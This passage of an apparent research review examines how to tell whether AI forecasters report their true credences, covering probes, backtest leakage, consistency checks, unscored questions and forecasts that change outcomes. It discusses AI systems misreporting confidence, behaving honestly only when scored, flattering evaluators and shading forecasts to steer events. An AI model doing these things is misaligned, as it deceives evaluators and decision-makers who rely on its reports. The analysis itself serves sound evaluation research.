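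The case is stronger for one of the general-purpose models, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time and the stated confidence did so only 69% of the time. Rescaling the stated numbers cannot close that gap, because it leaves their order unchanged. So this model's activations contain relevant information that its stated confidence leaves out. But Keeling and Street point out that information about truth is not yet a belief. A probe could also succeed if the activations recorded something that merely correlates with being right, such as how familiar the topic is.

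Miao and Ungar found one direction in a model's activations that tracks how often it answers a question correctly and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, that tracks the confidence it states. Pushing the activations along the second direction changed the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, one model's average rose from 45% to 86% when they pushed one way and fell to 18% when they pushed the other. The comparable experiment for the first direction would be to push along it and see whether the model hedges, checks its work or declines to answer more often. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model never uses the information in the first direction.

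Bets could distinguish between the two explanations. On questions where the model states 75% and the probe gives 44%, an evaluator could start a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the earlier estimate and offer the model a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if its answer is right. A model that acts on a credence of 75% should buy the ticket, and one that acts on 44% should refuse. The model's overconfidence is an honest mistake if it usually buys, but if it usually refuses, it knows more about its own accuracy than it reports. Kumaran's finding about abstaining suggests that models often act on the number they state, but it concerns a different task and doesn't settle the question for forecasts.

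Researchers are training models to state the confidence that a probe finds. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* does this by replacing the model's stated confidence with the probe's number in the training examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a similar method, based on agreement between repeated answers, failed its preregistered test on a small model and worked only after later changes. Such training can make the stated number more useful, but it cannot show that the number was the model's belief before training, since the model would learn to repeat a well-calibrated number from any source.

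### Missing evidence and poor reports

Ye and colleagues divide a system's forecasting shortfall into two parts without addressing what the system believes. The information gap is the loss from basing the best possible forecast on only the evidence the system gathered, rather than on all the evidence available at the time. The reporting gap is the further loss when the forecast the system reports falls short of the best one its gathered evidence would support.

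Suppose the articles a system has read support a 55% chance that a drug will work, but the system reports 65%. One more document, which it didn't open, would have moved the best forecast to 40% or 70%, with equal probability. Under the Brier score, the information gap from the unread document is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the reporting gap from saying 65% instead of 55% is 0.10² = 0.01. Their sum is 0.0325, which is also the average of (0.40 − 0.65)² and (0.70 − 0.65)². Ye and colleagues prove that the two gaps add up this way on average for any strictly proper scoring rule.

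To measure the gaps, they trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast from it, then froze the articles the model had collected before and after training. Both versions of the model forecast from each set and could not search for more. The figures are Brier scores in their original form, summed over all possible outcomes of each question.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
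|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| After training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the gain came from reporting. The better articles also helped two models from other companies, which suggests that the trained model had not just learned to find articles that helped only itself. Part of the improvement in reporting did not depend on the articles. Without them, training improved the model's score from 0.801 to 0.765, while giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

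An honest system can still have a large reporting gap. Ye and colleagues compare the report with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the evidence, and the system may have reasoned badly and then reported its conclusion honestly. If the articles support 55% and the system reports 65%, its credence could be 65%, 55% or anything else. The fund can swap the articles to learn whether to improve the system's research or its judgement, but to learn whether the system is honest, it needs evidence of how the system behaves when acting on its stated number would go against its interests.

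The swap and the probe also both depend on resolved questions. The swap uses them to score the forecasts, and the probe is trained on them to identify right answers. Neither can be fitted or checked directly on a question whose outcome nobody will record.

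## Whether a good record carries over to questions that cannot be checked

Many of the questions an evaluator cares about will resolve too late to be of use, or never. The system that gave Scott Alexander a 7% chance that the rate of colds would be halved by 2040 may have an excellent record on questions about the next few months, and it is natural to lean on that record. The argument for doing so has three premises:

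1. The system was calibrated on the questions that resolved.
2. The unresolved questions resemble those in every way that affects the system's calibration.
3. The system answers both kinds in the same way, whether or not anyone will score it.

The evaluator can expect the system to be calibrated on the unresolved questions too if its record is sound, its forecasting ability extends to those questions, and it reports what it believes. But the record may come from a test that leaked the answers. An honest system with a sound record may still be unable to make good estimates about 2040. Or it may have a good estimate for 2040 and report a different one.

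### Records built from past events

The safest way to build a record is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes. Since that can take years, researchers often run a backtest instead. They pick a past date, ask the model to forecast from what people knew then, and immediately score its forecasts against what has happened since. The model must have no information from after that date, which is hard to guarantee.

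The choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she could not have turned 100 before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and 10% in another allowed this kind of shortcut.

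Web searches also leak later information, even when the search engine is restricted to older pages. One search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page dated January that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Another search, for "wuhan" before December 2018, prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the later pandemic had affected the search engine's ranking.

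The model may also have read about the outcome during training. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling it to ignore later events fails because models cannot reliably tell when a piece of their knowledge dates from. Even a faint memory distorts the score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a drug a 40% chance of success, and the drug succeeded. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09. In the model of leakage used in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), moving a forecast halfway to the truth always removes three quarters of the error.

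The standard check for memorised answers compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier ones, the evaluator suspects a leak. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still failed the check. A model's knowledge is most complete for the period around its cutoff and then becomes outdated, so its forecasts can get worse over time without any leak.

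Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from stale knowledge, however many questions are scored. If a model's Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.10, its score without leakage could be 0.10 or anything worse. The evaluator needs an outside reference, such as a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. If the first model's score worsens by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones, the second model's worsens by 0.03, and the two models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate, then leakage accounts for the other 0.02. Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among frontier models, and no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. Backtests are therefore usable only with such a comparison, which many of them lack.

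A live benchmark asks about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, explains that it continually adds new questions because an earlier benchmark used a fixed set that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and the latest models' training data already ran past that period.

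Luck can still distort a live record. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 that considers the next American presidential election a coin flip, picks a winner, and bases all its forecasts for 2025 on that guess. It has an even chance of beating a calibrated rival, but will otherwise do badly. If several entrants gamble like this, one of them will probably rank first. The bigger limitation is that a live record contains only questions that resolve soon.

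### Questions unlike the ones that resolved

An error too small to notice in one-year forecasts can become large over twenty years. Suppose a system puts the chance of a certain kind of industrial accident at 2% a year and the real figure is 3%. Telling the two figures apart would take about 1,400 independent one-year forecasts. Over twenty years, the system's figure implies a 33% chance of at least one accident, and the real figure implies 46%.

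Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, because testing small probabilities takes many cases. Pooling all the system's 1% forecasts provides more cases, but most of them concern things like sporting upsets. A system can forecast those well and pandemics badly, since the two require different knowledge.

Calibration can fail to carry over even between sets of ordinary questions. For example, the model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence was much worse calibrated on unfamiliar sets of questions than on ones like those in its training. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' ability to forecast events after their training cutoffs varied greatly with the subject and with how the question was asked.

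Conditional questions are a clear case of this. They ask how likely an outcome is if something else happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before November 2026 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. Those systems are now out of date. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below top superforecasters on this kind of question.

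Newer figures should come from a benchmark the institute is preparing. The institute is also using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them score forecasts about choices that nobody made in the original game. It is still unclear whether skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to real policy, where forecasts about choices nobody made cannot be checked.

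Human forecasters with a good record in one field can do badly in another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated the progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the other direction, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reports that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast of how AI would develop, held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

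Top forecasters' most striking miss was giving AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that their forecasts about AI are miscalibrated. If the AI events they rate at 5% actually happen 20% of the time, any one of them is four times as likely to happen as it would be if the forecasts were calibrated. But people remember this forecast because it failed. If the forecasters had made twenty independent 5% forecasts about AI, the chance of at least one coming true would be 64% if the true rate were 5% and 99% if it were 20%. Learning only that at least one came true therefore favours the 20% rate by about 1.5 to 1. Todd's comparison is much better evidence because it covers many forecasts, most of them wrong in the same direction. But a single unexpected acceleration could have caused many of those errors, so they are weaker evidence than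 the same number of independent errors.

The result also depends on what counts as a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute asked an earlier panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains a forecast of 2% for 2027. The panel's question relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, and the panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%. A proof published in 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027, so the 2% will score very well even though AI solved a problem much sooner than most of the panel thought likely. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) instead requires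 that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result.

Evaluators may decide that a question is beyond an AI system's competence only after they see an answer they dislike. In July, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, set the forecasts aside because the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look". The objection may well be right, since the systems have little record on strange, society-wide events, but it would be more convincing if Alexander had made it before seeing the forecasts.

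### When nobody will score the answer

A system may also answer familiar questions differently when its score isn't at stake. If the evaluator scores a question with probability q, a system with credence p that reports r expects a Brier penalty of

q × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

For any q above zero, the best report is still r = p. If q is zero, the penalty is zero whatever the system reports. A proper scoring rule therefore gives a system no reason to be honest about a question it knows nobody will score. The system could round the number, flatter the evaluator or try to influence a decision without penalty.

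The formula also shows that an evaluator doesn't have to score every forecast. Suppose the fund has 1,000 forecasts, and establishing each outcome takes an analyst a day. The fund can collect all the forecasts, then draw 100 at random and score only those. As long as the system can't predict the draw, it still does best by reporting honestly on all 1,000.

However, the incentive is only a tenth as strong, which matters if the system has something else to gain. Suppose it also gains k times the probability it reports, like the system whose owner wanted the trial funded. Its best report is then p + k/(2q), where p is its actual credence and q is the fraction of questions the fund scores. With k = 0.02, it exaggerates by 1 percentage point if the fund scores every question and by 10 points if the fund scores a tenth of them. Multiplying each score by ten restores the original incentive but makes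 the total depend more on which questions happen to be selected.

The draw of questions to score must not depend on the outcome either. A question such as "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the evaluator scores only the long-range questions that resolve early, the system's expected penalty is proportional to p(1 − r)², where p is its credence and r is the credence it reports, so the system does best by reporting 100%.

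The system's behaviour depends on its own estimate of q for each question. If it can tell which questions the evaluator will score, it can be honest on those and say anything on the rest without harming its record. Random scoring also cannot include questions that will never resolve, and the system can often recognise these from their text, for example when they ask about the year 2100.

A language model may report its credences honestly even without an incentive to, since it need not calculate its score each time it answers. Training on resolved questions may have given it a general habit of honest forecasting, which it also applies to questions about 2100, or it may have learned to take care only with questions like those in its training. Its scores on resolved questions would look the same in both cases.

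The evidence on whether models can recognise test questions is indirect, but some of these questions are odd enough that a model could learn to treat them as tests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues quote one that was generated from a later news report. It asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask before the event. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that benchmark are similarly overspecific.

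Models also respond to hints about their situation. In a test by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, GPT-4o answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the prompt included a statement that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. However, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* reports that models struggle to date their own knowledge. If so, they may also struggle to tell whether a question has already resolved.

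None of this measures how well a model can tell scored questions from unscored ones. A prudent evaluator would assume that a capable system can do so, and would make this harder by drawing both kinds from the same sources and writing them in the same style.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors show up without any outcomes. If an event happens by 2030, it has also happened by 2035, so its chance by 2030 cannot exceed its chance by 2035. Suppose a system reports 40% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. At least one report must be wrong by 5 points or more. Replacing both with 35% would also improve the total Brier score whatever happens:

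| What happens | Total score for 40% and 30% | Total score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens by 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| It happens between 2030 and 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| It does not happen by 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The evaluator can establish this today with no knowledge of the subject, although it cannot tell which of the two reports is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied checks of this kind to GPT-4, now an old model. For 10.9% of events, its probabilities for the event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. When they reworded a question, its answers differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. They also asked about quantities that can only grow, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year, and its forecasts strongly violated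 this constraint in 16% of cases.

GPT-4 did worst on Bayes' rule. Multiplying P(A given B) by P(B) should give the same result as multiplying P(B given A) by P(A), since both equal the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 strongly violated this rule 58.8% of the time, partly because the threshold was stricter. The measure for this check takes a square root, so a gap of 4 points counts as a strong violation, compared with 20 points for the check on an event and its opposite.

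*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts different checks on one scale by calculating the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. A forecaster fails a check if this profit is at least as large as the one a bettor could guarantee against someone who gives two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 27% of checks of the 2030-and-2035 type and 58% of checks on an event and its opposite. Models have since improved on the simplest checks. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were excellent at keeping probabilities consistent across mutually exclusive outcomes and along chains of outcomes in which each implies the next.

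Passing such checks does not show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster can coherently report a 20% chance that an event happens by 2030 and a 30% chance that it happens by 2035, or report 60% and 80% instead, but at most one of these pairs can be right. A forecaster that always reports 50% passes several of the checks, even though its answers carry no information about the questions.

Several checks also miss overconfidence completely. If a coherent, calibrated forecaster squares all its odds, 80% (4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1) and 20% becomes 6%. The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, and a later deadline still never gets a lower probability than an earlier one. A check on conditional probabilities does catch the change. For example, if the original forecasts were 80% for a party winning, 50% for its tax bill passing if it wins, and 40% for both, squaring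 the odds changes them to 94%, 50% and 31%. To be coherent, the last forecast would have to be 47% (94% times 50%).

This may help explain a result in Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues' data. Across the models they tested, failures on this conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. But they tested few models, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so these correlations do not show that coherence produces accuracy.

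Their attempt to improve a forecaster suggests that gains on one consistency check don't carry over to others. They adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one type of contradiction, which reduced that type but did not reliably reduce others or improve accuracy. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues used prompting to make GPT-4 more consistent, its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If developers train systems to pass consistency checks, the checks will become less informative about anything they don't directly test.

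Consistency checks may still help expose dishonesty. According to the forum summary of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, GPT-4's contradictions almost certainly came from poor reasoning, but as models reason better, contradictions will become rarer and a better sign of lying. An evaluator could also check an unscored forecast against a related one that will be scored. If a system honestly reports a 30% chance of an event by next year, because that forecast will soon be scored, it cannot report less than 30% for the same event by 2035 without contradicting itself. It could still overstate the 2035 probability, though, and a capable system could lie without contradicting itself by answering every question as if it held a different but coherent set of credences.

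### Calibration without labelled answers

Researchers disagree about whether calibration is worth pursuing for methods that try to draw out what a model knows without labelled examples, meaning questions with known answers. Some think that anyone who proposes such a method should report its calibration, because people will rely on the probabilities. Others reply that developers seldom trust a model's stated probabilities. A developer who uses a model to flag dangerous requests measures false alarms, chooses a threshold that keeps them to a tolerable number, and then has testers try to get dangerous requests past it. On this view, nobody can be confident of a model's calibration on the cases that matter, because nobody can collect labelled examples that resemble them closely enough.

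The sceptics are right about calibration. Correcting a system's overconfidence requires questions with known answers, and applying the correction elsewhere assumes that the system is equally overconfident there. But their alternative also needs labels, since a developer has to know which alarms were false. It also suits a filter, which only has to rank dangerous requests above harmless ones, better than it suits a fund deciding how much to pay for a trial, which needs to know whether outcomes given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

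One proposed way around the problem is to ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the probability of an event is between 40% and 50%. A method that gets a model to say what it believes could then produce a usable probability without being calibrated itself. But the evaluator would have to trust that the method works on such questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right, and the outcome of an event in 2100 won't be known in time.

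## Forecasts that change the outcome

A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can help cause one, because depositors who read the forecast will hurry to withdraw their money. If the run then happens, it is poor evidence of how much the newspaper knew.

A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples. Drivers who follow an app's fastest route can congest it until it is no longer the fastest. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts forecast which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them, hoping to prove the forecasts wrong.

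### One honest answer, several or none

Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces r. For an ordinary forecast, f(r) is the same for every r, and an honest forecaster reports that number. A performative forecast changes the probability of the event, so the forecaster's credence depends on what it announces. The report matches the credence only at a fixed point, where f(r) = r.

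There can be more than one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a bank run after a newspaper's AI announces r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The second part of the formula is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts matches the actual probability of a run once readers have seen it. Other forecasts don't match. For example, announcing 30% produces a 24.6% chance of a run, and announcing 75% produces a 77.2% chance. If the newspaper kept updating its forecast to the latest probability, the forecast would move towards 10% if it started below 60%, and towards 90% if it started above. A newspaper that always chose the 90% forecast in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one that always chose 10%, but the 90% forecasts would lead to nine times as many bank runs.

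There may also be no honest answer. Suppose a regulator guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast is 50% or higher, and the chance of a run is 5% with the guarantee and 80% without it. Any forecast below 50% leaves the chance at 80%, and any other forecast cuts it to 5%, so every forecast is wrong by more than 30 percentage points. The forecaster's best expected Brier score is 0.25, which it gets by announcing exactly 50%, and someone who knew nothing about banks could get the same score that way.

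The regulator's sudden switch at 50% causes this problem. If the chance of a run instead fell steadily from 80% to 5% as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, a forecast of about 48% would be a fixed point. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this observation to a debate among economists. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied that at least one correct prediction must exist if the public's reaction has no sudden jumps. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f starts at or above the diagonal line f(r) = r and ends at or below it, so an unbroken graph must meet the line somewhere.

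### Why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

Even when there is exactly one honest answer, a forecaster may score better with a different one. Suppose a published forecast affects the trial of a drug. A high forecast attracts money for a larger trial, which is more likely to detect a real benefit, and a low forecast has the opposite effect. After an announcement of r, the drug's chance of success is

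f(r) = 0.7 + 0.3(r − 0.7).

The only fixed point is 70%. As before, the expected Brier score is the sum of a penalty for inaccuracy, (r − f(r))², and a penalty for uncertainty, f(r)(1 − f(r)).

| Announced | Resulting chance | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
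| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The forecaster gets its best score by announcing 85%, although it believes that the chance after that announcement is 74.5%. It would score as well by falsely claiming certainty as by giving the honest forecast.

The forecaster gains from a small lie because making success more likely reduces the uncertainty penalty by more than the lie adds. Announcing 71% instead of 70% leaves a gap of 0.7 percentage points between report and credence, which adds 0.00005 to the expected score. It also raises the chance of success to 70.3%, which lowers the uncertainty penalty by 0.0012, about 25 times as much.

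Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives the size of the best lie. For any best report strictly between 0 and 100%,

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½),

where f′(r) is the rate at which the announcement moves the probability. In the drug example, this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the gap between 85% and 74.5%. Honesty is best only if the announcement has no effect at the margin or the honest answer happens to be 50%.

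The drug example matches a model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), in which the truth drifts towards the forecast. The paper also models the reverse case, in which a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. Suppose the candidate's chance is 70% if the forecast is 50%, and moves towards 50% as the forecast becomes more extreme. Under Chan's formula, the honest forecast is 67.5%, but the best one under the Brier score is about 65%, which leaves the candidate with a 68% chance. A forecaster may therefore overstate or understate its credence, depending on how people react, and an evaluator who doesn't know how they react cannot correct the report.

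Chan suggests audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. In the drug example, a fine equal to the square of the exaggeration reduces the exaggeration from 15 points to about 4, but no finite fine eliminates it. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying entirely on the audit to deter misreporting would make honesty its best policy. But the audit has to detect what the system believes, and an evaluator who could do that would have little need for a scoring rule.

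The bank run shows how bad the incentive can be, because a newspaper AI that optimized only its Brier score would announce that a run was certain. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.09, where lower is better. Announcing a 100% chance of a run makes the actual chance 94.6% and lowers the expected score to 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has an expected score of 0.078.

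### How wrong the best-scoring report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every strictly proper rule and every honest answer short of certainty. The world could react to forecasts in a way that makes the honest answer the only fixed point but gives another report a better score. If every announcement came exactly true, the forecaster would choose whichever one scored best. If the influence were then weakened very slightly, so that only the honest answer came exactly true, the forecaster's earlier choice would still be almost accurate and would still score better.

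They also show that if the reaction f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth family, there is zero probability that any report strictly between 0% and 100% is both honest and optimal. The errors may still be small. Under the Brier score, the gap between the optimal report and the resulting probability is at most L times the report's distance from 50%, where L is the fastest rate at which a change in the report can move the probability. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the probability by at most a tenth of a point, the report can be wrong by at most 5 points. An error of that size is acceptable for many purposes, so the strength of the forecast's influence matters a great deal.

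For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. If G is the convex function that defines a proper rule, the error is f′(r) × G′(r)/G″(r). Choosing G′(r) = e^(Kr) makes G′(r)/G″(r) equal to 1/K for every r. With K = 30, the forecaster in the drug example would be wrong by 1 percentage point.

But the rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 30, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 26 billion times as large at 90% as at 10%. A human forecaster would have to risk fortunes on some questions and almost nothing on others, and an AI system trained on such a score would learn very little from questions with low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has the same defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also favours some fixed points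 over others. The version above would favour the 90% forecast of a bank run, and its mirror image would favour 10%, so the evaluator would have to decide in advance which outcome to encourage.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 forecasts with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions, and dropped 52 that took too long to solve. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the truth was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138.

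These figures depend on how strongly the simulated forecasts affect the world. The fitted line in the results implies an average maximum rate of about 0.56, nearly twice the rate in the drug example. Few real forecasts can have that much influence, so the simulation is better evidence that substantial errors are possible than that they are common.

### Whether real systems would learn to do this

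So far the forecaster has been an agent that knows how people will react and picks whatever report scores best. A trained AI system may not work like that. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which the incentive could still take hold:

- The system may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because its developers designed it to or because it learned to.
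- Developers or customers may select among systems by their scores, so that the ones that influence outcomes survive.
- A system trained only on past events may carry over a habit of seeking good scores to a setting where it knows that its forecasts matter.
- Developers may one day build powerful systems by some method other than gradual adjustment of the model's parameters.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the most common kind of training doesn't directly reward influence. Suppose a system announces 85% for many drugs like the one above, and 74.5% of them succeed. Standard gradient training moves the report towards 74.5%, which would have scored best on those outcomes, and ignores that a different announcement would have changed them. If the system adopted each new frequency as its next report, it would go from 85% to 74.5%, then 71.4%, then 70.4%, and settle at the honest 70%.

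In the bank example, the same training would lead to a forecast of 10% or 90%, depending on where the system started. The training favors neither forecast, which is safer than favoring predictable disasters. But what happened to depositors would still depend on an arbitrary starting point.

Other training methods restore the incentive. If the system tries different announcements, waits for the outcome that follows each one, and repeats whichever scored best, it will learn to say 85%. Much reinforcement learning works this way. Turtel and colleagues' method of comparing several answers to one question is safer because all the answers share one outcome, so making that outcome more predictable improves all their expected scores and gives none an advantage. The method also used only past events, which the forecasts could not affect.

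Selection by live results is harder to rule out, because it happens whenever a developer keeps the best-scoring version or a fund buys it. But it may favor dishonest forecasters only weakly. The dishonest forecaster in the drug example leads by 0.009, and each version would need to make about 6,000 independent forecasts before a lead of that size could be clearly distinguished from luck. If the forecasts had more influence on the outcome, fewer would be needed.

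The incentive also shrinks when a forecaster is one of many. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a simple prediction market, a trader's error is at most proportional to its share of the market. If the drug forecast came from a hundred equally weighted traders, each would be wrong by at most 0.15 points. But a hundred copies of one AI system might not count as a hundred traders if their developer trains or selects them for their combined score.

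Systems are therefore least likely to seek influence when developers train them on past questions, with standard gradients or shared outcomes. Even these systems could do so through Hudson's third route, and a system that reasons at length about how to get a good score could follow that route without any training on live outcomes.

### Influence without any incentive

A forecast can change behaviour even if the forecaster has no goals or knowledge. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to choose when your choice has already been predicted. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both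 boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

In one experiment, 41% of participants took only box B when told that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents. The supposed AI made no predictions, so believing it could predict was enough to make some people give up a dollar.

In another experiment, 201 participants made the choice five times and saw the results after each round. For one group the AI always predicted that people would take only box B, and for the other it always predicted that they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although its predictions never changed. Accuracy clearly rose only in the group predicted to take both boxes, where 69.4% of people did so in the last round.

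Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the participants in that group had an ordinary reason to adapt, because box B was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. A random wheel that always left box B empty might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. The comparison with the wheel in the earlier experiment is better evidence that the AI label itself changes behaviour. The rise in accuracy does show that a live record can be misleading, since someone who saw only the predictions and choices would conclude that the AI was getting better at reading people.

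### Forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the influence is to score only forecasts that nobody sees. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After the system answers, a random draw determines whether people read the answer. Usually they do, and the system gets a reward of zero. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. Because the system is rewarded only for hidden answers, which cannot influence people, it does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads its answer.

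*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so there is no causal path from the real world to the reward.

The design removes the incentive, but its answers may be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if the prediction stayed hidden, and 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the prediction if investors saw it. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true once published, but nothing in the training led the network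 towards it.

Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer is not in the situation it describes. This objection is serious if the reader wants to know what will happen, but not if they want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that keep themselves from coming true. In the regulator example, a counterfactual oracle would report an 80% chance of a run, the regulator would guarantee the deposits, and the chance would fall to 5%. The regulator would have received the information it needed, even though no forecast it could read would have been a fixed point.

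An evaluator who compared those published warnings with what happened would think the system far too alarmist. Only the hidden forecasts provide a fair test, but scoring one about a drug requires someone to run the trial without the benefit of reading it. If the owners would cancel any trial for which they had no forecast, there would be no outcome to score the hidden forecast against. They also can't ask a second system the same question instead, because the first system would then be predicting what happens after people read the second system's answer.

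*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding forecasts only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real forecasts, but it leaves the evaluator with no hidden forecasts to check. An evaluator who hides real forecasts at random can also measure how much forecasts influence outcomes, by comparing the outcomes after published forecasts with those after hidden ones.

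Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the system to a short list of safe answers. This may stop it from writing a manipulative essay, but a forecast can still change the outcome, since a single percentage can start a bank run. They accept that the design works worst for questions where giving an answer makes that answer likely to come true.

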